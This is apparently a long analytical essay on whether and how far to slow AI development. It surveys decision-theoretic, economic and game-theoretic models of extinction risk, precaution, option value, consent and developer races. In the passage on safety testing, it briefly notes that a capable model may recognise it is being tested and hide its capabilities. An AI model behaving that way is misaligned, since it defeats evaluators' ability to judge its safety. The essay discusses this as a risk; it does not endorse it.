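Häggström warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's 2% to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, the chance of extinction would pass 50% at the 35th. Aaronson's limit covers AI development as a whole, so the first few releases could reach it. Häggström doesn't give a limit of his own, but he puts the current risk in double-digit percentages and thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release anything.

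### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

If there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, reasoning by expected value lets a tiny probability of an enormous value outweigh any certain moderate value. Philosophers call this awkward consequence fanaticism. Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky devised and Nick Bostrom later wrote up as a dialogue, illustrates it. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for the victim's wallet anyway and promises to come back tomorrow with an astronomical reward. The victim thinks this is almost certainly a lie. But if he puts the chance that it is true at one in a quadrillion, the mugger only has to promise something worth more than a quadrillion wallets for handing over the wallet to have the higher expected value.

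Some arguments about extinction come close to this. Bostrom estimates that 10¹⁶ people could yet live on Earth, so a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would mean an expected loss of 10 billion lives. As Häggström notes, some of Bostrom's other estimates, which include lives in distant galaxies or minds run on computers, are so large that even a 10⁻³⁰ risk would mean an expected loss of trillions. Anyone who took these estimates literally would struggle to justify even everyday actions.

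Fanaticism can favour risk-taking as well as caution. By the same arithmetic, a tiny chance that AI will create an immense and happy future could justify almost any risk taken to build it.

Fanaticism is surprisingly hard to reject without accepting something else that seems wrong. Suppose a dying woman has one good year left, and a stranger with magical powers offers her a series of trades. Each trade multiplies her remaining years by ten but her chance of getting them by 0.99. Each trade looks worth taking. After 2,000 of them, she has given up a certain year for about a one in 540 million chance of an unimaginably long life, and she will almost certainly die at once.

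Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) that every theory of such choices has one of three unwelcome features. On a reckless theory, the whole series of trades is worth making. On a timid theory, she may stop at some point, and so turn down an arbitrarily large reward to avoid a slightly higher risk. On the third kind of theory, each trade is worth making but the whole series is not, which means denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

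Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues for accepting the reckless answer because the alternatives are worse. He argues that people who reject it must either treat similar gambles inconsistently or let minute differences in probability make an absurdly large difference to their judgements. He also argues that if there is a ceiling on how valuable the world as a whole can be, the amount a new benefit adds depends on how close the world already is to that ceiling. Whether to take a gamble today could then depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, even though nobody can now affect them.

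Bradley Monton takes the opposite view in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake, and puts his own threshold at about one in 2 quadrillion. But it is hard to decide what the threshold should apply to. Any particular sequence of 60 coin tosses is less likely than Monton's threshold, yet one of these sequences must occur whenever someone tosses a coin 60 times. Also, people who ignore each small risk separately will ignore the combined risk, which may be large.

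This dispute mostly doesn't affect the AI case, because the survey answers and forecasts range from a fraction of a percent to more than 10%. Even a 0.1% risk, which people routinely insure their homes against, is 2 trillion times Monton's threshold. Someone can therefore reject fanaticism and still accept that the probability of an AI catastrophe is not negligible.

The case would be different for anyone who believed the lowest estimate titotal mentions, one in 100 billion. The expected number of deaths among people now alive would then be 0.08, and the case for restraint would depend on counting vast numbers of future people. A single person or company may also have little influence on the risk, even if the total risk is not small. If one company's pause lowered the risk by one in 100,000, it would save 80,000 lives in expectation. That is an ordinary reason to act, like the reason to vote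 in a large election, and it doesn't depend on counting future people.

### How much risk the gains could justify

The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculates how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, and carries a constant annual risk of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to run it. Continuing is worthwhile as long as

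*δ* × *v* < *g*,

where *δ* is the hazard rate, *g* is the growth rate and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. With a 1% hazard rate, the left side is 6% and the right side is 10%, so it is worth starting. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when *v* reaches 10. With a 2% hazard rate, the left side is already 12%, and they should never start.

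How long they continue depends on their risk aversion, *γ*, which measures how quickly the value of additional consumption falls as consumption grows. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. If *γ* is 2, well-being is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level, so well-being is 6 now and can never exceed 7. The table shows the best choice when the hazard rate is 1%.

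| Risk aversion *γ* | Years of running the AI | Growth in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

Jones's second model replaces the annual hazard with a one-time risk at the moment society adopts the AI. Adoption is worthwhile if the risk is below a cutoff. He calculates the cutoff for 10% growth and for a "singularity" that brings infinite consumption immediately. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

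| Risk aversion *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The row for *γ* = 2 shows why infinite wealth makes little difference. In the model's units, the future without AI is worth 325, because people would keep getting richer at 2% a year. Infinite consumption raises this only to a ceiling of 350. The gamble puts the whole 350 at risk to gain 25, so the highest acceptable risk is 25/350, or 7.1%. The value of longer lives has no such ceiling. If AI also halves the death rate, the future is worth 467, and the acceptable risk rises to 142/467, or 30%.

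At the other extreme, if *γ* is 1 or less, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. This is fanaticism in favour of building AI, and Jones finds it unappealing. He notes that economists usually assume *γ* is above 1.

The third claim is therefore fairly secure when the benefit is wealth. With *γ* at 2 or more, even unlimited wealth would not justify a 10% risk. The claim is much less secure when the benefit is a longer life. Giving more weight to the future weakens it further, because future generations would live longer too. When Jones lowers the discount rate far enough, a one-off risk of up to 91% becomes acceptable in exchange for infinite consumption and the halved death rate, even if *γ* is 3.

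These results depend on two assumptions that favour taking the risk. Jones compares adopting AI immediately with never adopting it, so a society that declines AI loses its medical benefits forever. A society that only postponed AI would lose far less, and he acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety work can still lower the danger. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, because it also rules out everything survivors could have gone on to do.

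### How much is at stake

Writers who emphasise future generations often assume that preventing extinction this century would save an astronomical number of lives. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that this assumption fails if the risk is high and stays high, because humanity may survive this century and go extinct in the next.

A simple version of his argument assumes that humanity faces the same risk *r* in every century and that each century it survives is worth *v*, which now stands for the value of a century. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is 20%, the future is worth four centuries, and halving the risk in the present century alone raises that to 4.5. If the risk is 2%, the future is worth 49 centuries, but halving the present century's risk still adds only half a century. In this model, cutting this century's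 risk by a given proportion is worth the same whether the risk is high or low.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, halving this century's risk adds 100 centuries' worth of value. People who claim the stakes are astronomical therefore have to argue that humanity will become much safer once the present danger has passed. AI might be a temporary danger if most of its risk is transition risk. But other threats would also have to become rare, and it is hard to see why they would unless AI helped to remove them.

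The argument for restraint doesn't depend on future generations. Häggström calls them "an impractical detour" when AI may threaten people alive today. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, leaves them out of his main calculation. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when setting safety rules. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

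Jones's main case assumes a 1% chance of extinction within ten years. It also assumes that safety spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade. Jones then varied his assumptions in 10 million simulations, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1%. It was zero in a third of the simulations, where the danger was low or spending did little to reduce it.

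Spending to reduce a risk is worthwhile when the product of three numbers is above 1: the share of the avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, the number of years available, and the value of removing all the avoidable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the extinction risk were 0.1%, the product would be 0.3 and the best amount to spend would be nothing.

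The calculation relies on a guess about how effective safety spending is, and it covers spending on safety, not slower development. Still, it shows that the stakes can be large enough to justify considerable sacrifice even without counting future generations. Jones's business school quotes him as saying that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Stanford GSB, 2026).

### When the worst case dominates the calculation

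Jones assumes particular values for the danger, whereas Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considers what happens when nobody knows how bad the extremes could be. Suppose economic growth varies around a known average, but nobody knows how widely. Past data contain a lot of information about ordinary years but very little about extreme ones, so an analyst has to allow for the possibility that growth varies much more than the data suggest.

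This allowance produces a "fat tail", in which the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as its size increases. In Weitzman's model, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises faster than that probability falls, so the amount people should give up today to guarantee one more unit in the future grows without limit. He calls this result the dismal theorem and describes it as a "generalized precautionary principle" for situations where the possible loss has no known bound.

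Weitzman makes the result finite by assuming a value for the survival of civilisation. If that value is 1,000 times annual consumption per person and *γ* is 2, people should give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of losing everything. Well-being is then 1,001 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today's level, so it is 1,000 today. A 0.5% chance of losing everything lowers expected well-being by 5 units, the same loss as cutting consumption to a sixth of today's level. The answer depends heavily on the value assigned to civilisation, which nobody knows how to measure. If it were only 100 times annual consumption, the same method would give a sacrifice of 33%.

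William Nordhaus, who has also built influential models of climate policy, disagreed. His *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, and *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) set out his objections further. The theorem assumes that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. On that assumption, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is another case of fanaticism. A fat tail alone also doesn't guarantee an infinite expected loss. In a simplified version of the model, that depends on how fat the tail is and how averse people are to risk.

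Nordhaus also points out that the theorem includes no policies. An asteroid impact might dominate the expected loss, but if no policy could prevent the impact, it would have no bearing on what governments should do. Similarly, the risk of an AI catastrophe, however severe, supports a pause only if the pause would make the catastrophe less likely.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) replied that he cared more about the idea than its mathematical form. He noted that Nordhaus's climate models use the same family of utility functions that Nordhaus was criticising. Those models also assume a particular relationship between temperature and economic damage, and an equally plausible one would call for much stricter limits on emissions. Nordhaus is right that the infinite result comes from a questionable assumption, but Weitzman's main point remains because a finite answer would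 still depend on guesses about the worst case.

Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible catastrophes besides climate change, though he considers climate change more worrying. He also opposes the common practice of dropping very unlikely outcomes from the analysis, arguing that nobody is justified in setting a small, poorly known probability to exactly zero.

### Precaution without reliable probabilities

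If the probabilities are too uncertain to use, decision-makers can look for a rule that works without probabilities. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action before anyone has proved harm. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a mild version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Taleb and colleagues propose a much stricter rule. If an action might cause global ruin, they would require its supporters to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

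Taleb and colleagues apply their precautionary rule only to ruin that could spread through the whole system. They think harm from nuclear power would be comparatively limited, but they want severe restrictions on genetically modified crops. Weitzman reaches the opposite conclusion about the crops, arguing that natural selection has already tested countless genetic combinations, so plants bred for human purposes are unlikely to outcompete wild ones. People who take extreme risks equally seriously can therefore disagree about which technologies a precautionary rule should cover.

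In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower rule based on maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following John Rawls, he thinks maximin is reasonable when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the alternatives have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, so that the rule doesn't apply to every imaginable disaster.

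The AI case plausibly meets the first and third conditions, but the second is more doubtful. People in rich countries may care relatively little about becoming richer still, but someone with an incurable disease cares very much about a possible cure. Jones's results support this doubt, because the acceptable risk rises steeply once AI lengthens lives.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticises broad versions of the precautionary principle but defends a special rule for catastrophes. He argues that if the worst case is bad enough, regulators may act against it even without a reliable estimate of its probability. They must still consider what the precautions would cost and what new risks they would create.

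Neil Manson objects in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid an action, it may also forbid the precaution. For example, cutting emissions might damage the economy, which might lead to political conflict, which might end in nuclear war. The rule would then prohibit both cutting emissions and not cutting them.

Taleb and colleagues treat ruin as infinitely bad. If developing AI and pausing it both carry some chance of ruin, then both have an infinite expected loss, and comparing expected losses cannot identify the better option. One solution is to choose whichever option makes ruin less likely, but that requires at least a rough comparison of probabilities, which treating ruin as infinitely bad was supposed to make unnecessary.

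Defenders of precaution can reply that far-fetched scenarios don't count. That reply works better against Manson's example than against worries about an AI pause, because a pause could plausibly go wrong. A less careful developer might take the lead, or a pandemic might strike that better AI could have stopped. The fifth claim is therefore too strong. Restraint carries some danger of ruin, and its supporters need to show that this danger is smaller than the one it removes.

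### Waiting in order to learn

Delay can also be valuable because it preserves a choice. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed projects that nobody can undo. A government deciding whether to flood a wild valley for a dam can always build the dam later, but it cannot restore the valley after flooding it. If the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, waiting has a benefit that a simple comparison of average gains and losses leaves out. Economists call this benefit option value.

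Suppose a new AI system has a 95% chance of being safe and bringing a gain of 100, and a 5% chance of causing a loss of 1,000. (A finite loss keeps the arithmetic simple.) Releasing it now has an expected value of

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45.

Suppose a delay reduces the payoff by 10 but lets the developer find out for certain whether the system is safe. The developer will release only a safe system, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85. If the developer learns nothing during the delay and releases the system anyway, waiting is worth only 35. With a test that detects a fraction *q* of dangerous systems and never rejects a safe one, waiting is worth 35 + 50*q*. Waiting is then better than immediate release only if the test detects more than a fifth of dangerous systems.

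Häggström gives three reasons to doubt that present safety tests are good enough. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet after release. A sufficiently capable model may recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do. Testers also have to use the model to test it, so they may be exposed to the danger before they know about it. Häggström takes these problems as reasons to stop, but they also weaken the case for a short delay. Waiting a few months for more tests of the same kind may achieve little, while a longer pause could be worthwhile if it produced better methods.

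It also matters whether a society can undo the delay. Weitzman notes that climate policy faces irreversible choices on both sides, since governments cannot quickly remove greenhouse gases from the air or recover money spent on clean technology that proves unnecessary. A pause in AI development is easier to reverse than extinction, but a careful developer that loses its lead may never regain it. If a reckless developer takes its place, the pause could itself contribute to ruin.

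"The AI Dilemma", a forum post that extends Jones's first paper, adds the option of a pause to his model. The original code contained an error. In the corrected version from August 2025, a pause is the best choice for some parameter values. Pausing is therefore a serious option even in a model that allows large gambles, but whether it is the best one depends on how much safer it would make AI.

### Gambling with other people's lives

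The calculations so far have treated humanity as a single decision-maker. Even if the gamble were good on average, the billions of people who bear the risk could object that nobody asked for their consent.

Their answers would also differ. In Jones's first model with *γ* at 2, a person with average American consumption should accept a hazard of up to 1.7% a year in return for 10% growth. Someone with half that consumption should accept up to 4%, and someone with twice as much only 0.8%. Poorer people have more to gain from growth, so a single worldwide limit would be too strict for some people and too lax for others.

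Medicine deals with this problem through informed consent, which allows each patient to refuse. Häggström finds that this rule doesn't transfer well to AI, because no large engineering project could go ahead if every person on Earth had a veto. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that nothing less than a right to opt out should be called informed consent. Häggström therefore looks for collective approval instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks nothing like this has happened yet, but he cites polls suggesting that most people in Western countries would support slowing AI development.

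People who might die without a new treatment have not agreed to a pause either. Lack of consent therefore also counts against restraint, unless exposing people to a new danger is worse than withholding a possible benefit. Many people think it is worse. They think a doctor may not secretly give a patient a risky drug, even if it would probably help, but they don't think every doctor who declines to prescribe it wrongs the patient. The risk of extinction also differs from most risks that people impose on one another, such as those from driving, because extinction would leave nobody to compensate. Neither point makes every risk impermissible, but both are reasons to demand more than a favourable average outcome.

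### From one developer's restraint to everyone's

Suppose five developers each impose an independent 1% risk of ruin, for a total of 4.9%. If one stops and the others carry on as before, the total falls to 3.9%. But the other four may compete harder for the customers and staff it gives up. If this raises the risk from each to 1.3%, the total becomes 5.1%, slightly higher than if the first developer had continued.

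The last claim in the argument matters because the fourth and fifth claims can be true for all developers together even when they are false for one acting alone. If all five developers in the example halved their risk together, the total risk would fall to 2.5% without any of them giving its rivals a lead. Häggström concludes that appeals to individual companies will probably not be enough, and he calls for strict regulation in the United States, followed soon afterwards by binding international agreements.

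## Why rivals take risks that none would choose alone

A developer without rivals could spend as long as it liked on safety, because nobody would overtake it. The same developer may accept far more danger when others are close behind. Economists and philosophers have built several models of how this happens, which differ on whether more competitors increase the danger and whether fear of a larger catastrophe would slow anyone down.

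### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.7, the winner's AI has a 70% chance of working and otherwise causes a disaster.

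A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity and ranges from 0, if the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team with no rivals would choose full safety, because it would finish first anyway. But when teams know one another's capabilities, the leader has to worry about the runner-up. Suppose the leader's capability is higher by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up can expect 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from letting it win. By choosing a safety level just under 0.4, the runner-up would finish first and could expect almost 0.4, so it will overtake. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety until overtaking no longer pays. That happens at 0.4, where the runner-up can expect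 0.2 whether it overtakes or not. In general, the leader's best safety level is

*s* = lead ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. In the example, the chance of disaster is 60%. With an enmity of 1 it would be 80%, and with an enmity of 0.2 the leader could afford full safety.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*. When *µ* is high, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety. The table shows the average chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with *µ* set to 2.

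| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

Enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous because losing to an enemy is worse. Extra teams usually add to the danger too, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. The race is safest when teams don't know even their own capabilities. A team that knows nothing about its position has little reason to cut safety, because the cut probably won't change who wins, but if it knows a rival is just behind, it can see that the cut may decide the race.

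Both patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team rarely beats several others, so adding teams can reduce the danger. With *µ* at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. And when capability matters little and enmity is low, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement, so the model is a weak argument for secrecy between rivals.

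The teams gain nothing from taking these risks, because the most capable team wins in every version of the model, just as it would if everyone chose full safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which uses the model to study profit-sharing, gives a formula for each team's expected payoff before it learns its capability. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and full information, the expected payoff is 0.29 each, compared with 0.5 if both chose full safety.

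### When only the careless developer suffers

In that race, a disaster hits everyone equally. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) starts from the milder assumption that a setback wipes out everything the careless developer has gained but leaves its careful rival unharmed. Developers in the model copy whichever competitors are doing well rather than calculating the best strategy, so successful behaviour spreads through the industry.

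Careless developers work *k* times as fast as careful ones and suffer a setback with probability *r*. In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than any income along the way. Two careful developers share the prize, as do two careless ones, who reach it sooner but may lose it. The careful pair does better on average if *r* is above 1 − 1/*k*.

Carelessness can still spread at higher risks, because a careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. Careful behaviour has the advantage only if *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*k*). If careless developers are one and a half times as fast, the two limits are 33% and 78%. Between these limits, all the developers would do better by being careful, but imitation makes them careless. With five developers in each race instead of two, the upper limit rises to 94%.

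A personal setback should encourage caution more than a shared one, since a careful developer can protect itself from it. Han and colleagues tested this by letting the setback hit the careful rival too. In short races the limits stayed the same, because a careful developer that has already lost the prize has almost nothing left to lose. The change mattered in long races, where developers depend on the income they earn each round. If precautions cost a quarter of the market's income per round and nobody monitors safety, a developer that starts out careful and then copies its rival has the advantage over a careless one only when the risk is above 25% for a personal setback, or above 50% for a shared one.

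*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) varies which developers compete with each other. The results hardly changed when every developer had the same number of competitors, but unsafe behaviour became much less common when a few developers had a great many competitors and most had only a few. This suggests that a regulator could influence a whole industry through a small number of companies that have many competitors.

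These models describe recoverable accidents better than ruin. In them, developers carry on after a setback and keep learning from one another, which nobody could do after a catastrophe that ended the race. The models also measure welfare by the developers' average gains. When Han and colleagues find that carelessness is best for everyone at risks below 33%, they mean everyone in the race, so the finding wouldn't justify exposing the public to a risk anywhere near that high.

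### Why a larger catastrophe may not slow the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the risk of an extremely severe catastrophe would not make developers slow down if the catastrophe would hit the loser of the race as hard as the winner.

Two rivals can each deploy a very powerful AI system worth *V*. Whoever deploys first is the leader and pays a cost *I*. The system is safe with probability *π*. If it is safe, the follower gets a share *S* of its value and the leader gets the rest. If it is not, both suffer a loss of *D*. Their expected payoffs are

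leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines. A rival that compares leading with following subtracts one line from the other, and the catastrophe drops out. Leading is better whenever (1 − 2*S*)*πV* is greater than *I*, so the rivals will race once *V* is above

*V*ₚ = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

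Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires *V* to be above

*V*ₛ = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*).

Suppose the winner takes everything, so *S* is 0, and let *π* be 0.9 and *I* be 10. Racing then starts when *V* reaches 11.1, whatever the size of *D*. But deployment is worthwhile only when *V* is above 122 if *D* is 1,000, or above 1,122 if *D* is 10,000. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Its width is *V*ₛ − *V*ₚ, so it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. (Tan's formal proposition subtracts in the opposite order, which is a sign error.) In this model, a larger catastrophe makes deployment a worse decision but doesn't delay it.

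Even a leader that waited until *V* reached 122 would deploy too early, because it would be ignoring its rival's losses. Someone who cared about both would count *D* twice and wait until *V* reached 233. Counting the rest of humanity would raise the threshold much further.

The weak point of the argument is that the catastrophe cancels out of a developer's decision only if the developer assumes its rival will deploy. With *V* at 50 and *D* at 1,000, the leader's payoff is 45 − 100 − 10 = −65 and the follower's is −100, so leading is better than following. But if neither deploys, both get 0. A developer that was sure its rival would hold back would hold back too, since deploying would give it −65.

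Tan assumes that the rival will go ahead, arguing that the race has already begun and the rival is already speeding up. The argument's strength therefore depends on how certain each side is that the other will go ahead. If they seriously doubt it, the size of the catastrophe matters again and can give both sides a reason to hold back.

Tan makes a similar point by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A country that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive if its rival also refrains. Waiting is therefore worth roughly 0, and a country should strike only if the gain is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, where *π* is now the chance that the strike succeeds. This threshold rises with *D*, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. With the same numbers, the threshold would be 122, which is also the point at which deploying AI becomes worthwhile in itself.

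The leader and follower could also both gain by waiting together, though neither can safely wait alone. A comparison at a single moment leaves out this gain. Tan assumes that *π* rises as safety research continues. If research removes about 40% of the remaining danger each year, two more years would raise *π* from 0.9 to about 0.96. At a *V* of 50, the leader's payoff would rise from −65 to slightly above zero, and the follower's expected loss would fall from 100 to 37.

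### Racing because the rival seems less careful

So far both rivals have been equally safe. In practice a developer may think its own methods are better. Being overtaken would then increase the chance of catastrophe as well as cost it the prize. If the winner takes everything, the advantage of leading over following becomes

*π*ₛₑₗₑ*V* − *I* + *D*(*π*ₛₑₗₑ − *π*ᵣᵢᵥₐₗ),

where *π*ₛₑₗₑ is the developer's estimate of its own chance of deploying safely and *π*ᵣᵢᵥₐₗ is its estimate of its rival's. Tan calls the last term the saviour premium.

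The catastrophe counts in the calculation again, but now as a reason to race. If *D* is 1,000 and a developer thinks it is one percentage point safer than its rival, the premium is 10, which covers the cost of deployment. The developer would then rather lead than follow even if the AI were worth nothing. If *D* is 10,000, a tenth of a percentage point is enough. So among developers that think they are safer than their rivals, those that fear catastrophe most have the strongest reason to race.

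Tan gives real examples, including Elon Musk, who presented his company xAI as a corrective to the approach of OpenAI and Google. The reasoning isn't always self-serving, because if someone is certain to deploy, the world is better off when the safest developer does it first. But two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, and at least one must be wrong. The premium can also make a developer hold back. If *D* is 1,000, a developer that thought its rival was five percentage points safer would prefer to follow until *V* reached 67, instead of 11.

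### The most reckless developer sets the standard

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies developers that choose how far to loosen the restrictions on their AI. Looser restrictions make a product stronger, but loosening them past an unknown threshold causes catastrophe. The threshold is the same for every developer, so the total risk depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions.

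A developer that is stricter than the loosest one gives up some of its chance of winning without making the world any safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match. All the developers therefore end up with the same standard, even if they disagree about how much risk is worth taking. The developer that values winning most, relative to its fear of catastrophe, limits how strict that standard can be, because it is the first to be tempted by a looser one.

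The danger this creates depends on how decisive a small advantage is, which Polborn measures with a number, *α*. Against a single rival, a product that is 10% stronger wins 57% of the time if *α* is 3 and 95% of the time if *α* is 30. Suppose risk rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen, and the most reckless developer thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning would be good. With two developers, the safest possible equilibrium has a 6.7% chance of catastrophe if *α* is 3 and a 41.7% chance if *α* is 30. A single developer would take no risk, because it would get the prize anyway.

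More competitors make this race safer. With five developers instead of two, the risks fall to 4.5% and 32%. A small advantage is less likely to win against four rivals than against one, but a catastrophe is just as deadly for the developer that causes it. Armstrong and colleagues mostly find the opposite, because in their race an extra team tends to narrow the leader's margin. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether having fewer frontier developers would be safer.

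Polborn's result depends on the assumption that a second developer adds no danger by matching the first. That is plausible if a kind of technology is either safe or unsafe for everyone who builds it. But if each system could fail in its own way, a developer would still make the world safer by staying strict, and so would have some reason to.

### Honest mistakes by well-meaning developers

People can also take too much risk when they aren't competing for a prize. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone and differ only in their judgement. Each of them can take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and its effects are the same whoever takes it. If the step is harmful, one person who wrongly thinks it isn't can cause the harm for everyone.

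Such mistakes add up across people as repeated risks do over time. If ten developers judge independently and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to act, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. In 1859, for example, the landowner Thomas Austin brought rabbits to Australia because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

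If all ten developers relied on the same flawed safety test, the chance would be only 5%. Frontier developers probably fall in between, since they read the same research but have different staff and methods.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that anyone in this position should ask why nobody else has acted. Someone about to act first is probably the most optimistic person in the group, and should lower their estimate of the benefit. In one of their examples, each person in a group of two should act only if the benefit looks larger than about half the typical error in their estimates. In a group of four, it should look larger than the whole typical error. The opposite problem arises when any one party can block a project, as with a treaty that every signatory must ratify. The most pessimistic party then decides the outcome, and good projects may fail.

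*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the original paper's advice to conform, and that the original paper admits this. That is a fair reason not to discourage independent action in general. But it is weaker evidence about ruin, because if a past mistake had ended human history, nobody would be left to record it.

The saviour premium and the unilateralist's curse need different remedies, although Tan treats the first as a version of the second. Developers might escape the curse by pooling their evidence and agreeing that a step is harmful. The premium could persist even then, because two developers might both think deployment is a terrible idea and still hurry to deploy, each convinced that the other would do it worse.

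### Do developers simply like the odds?

Sceptics doubt that competition pushes AI developers into risks they would rather avoid. The people who build AI would share in its benefits and die in its catastrophes like everyone else, so they already have good reasons not to be reckless. In the sceptics' view, developers keep going because they think the risk is low or the gains are enormous. If so, the dispute is an ordinary disagreement about facts and values, and an agreement to slow down wouldn't give developers anything they want.

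One explanation is that a developer compares the risk it adds with the advantage it gains. Suppose a company thinks its rivals already create a 5% risk of catastrophe. Skipping a month of tests would add 0.1 percentage points to that risk but raise the company's chance of staying in business from 50% to 60%. Its managers might accept that trade, since they could die in a catastrophe caused by a rival anyway. If five companies each made ten decisions like this, together they would add about five percentage points, roughly doubling the danger to a level none of them would have chosen.

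Much of the evidence cited for a trap could also be explained by disbelief in the danger. Tan points out that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, while experts were warning of extinction. That could be because the danger drops out of a racer's calculation, or because the people in charge didn't believe the warnings. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its "Superalignment" team, which worked on the safety of future systems, after both of its leaders resigned. Competitive pressure could explain that, but so could a belief that the work wasn't urgent.

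A developer that admits to a high risk and carries on isn't necessarily forced to by competition either. In Jones's calculations, a society with fairly ordinary attitudes to risk would accept a 29% chance of extinction in return for faster growth and doubled life expectancy. Someone who expected benefits on that scale might build AI at a 10% risk of extinction even with no competitors.

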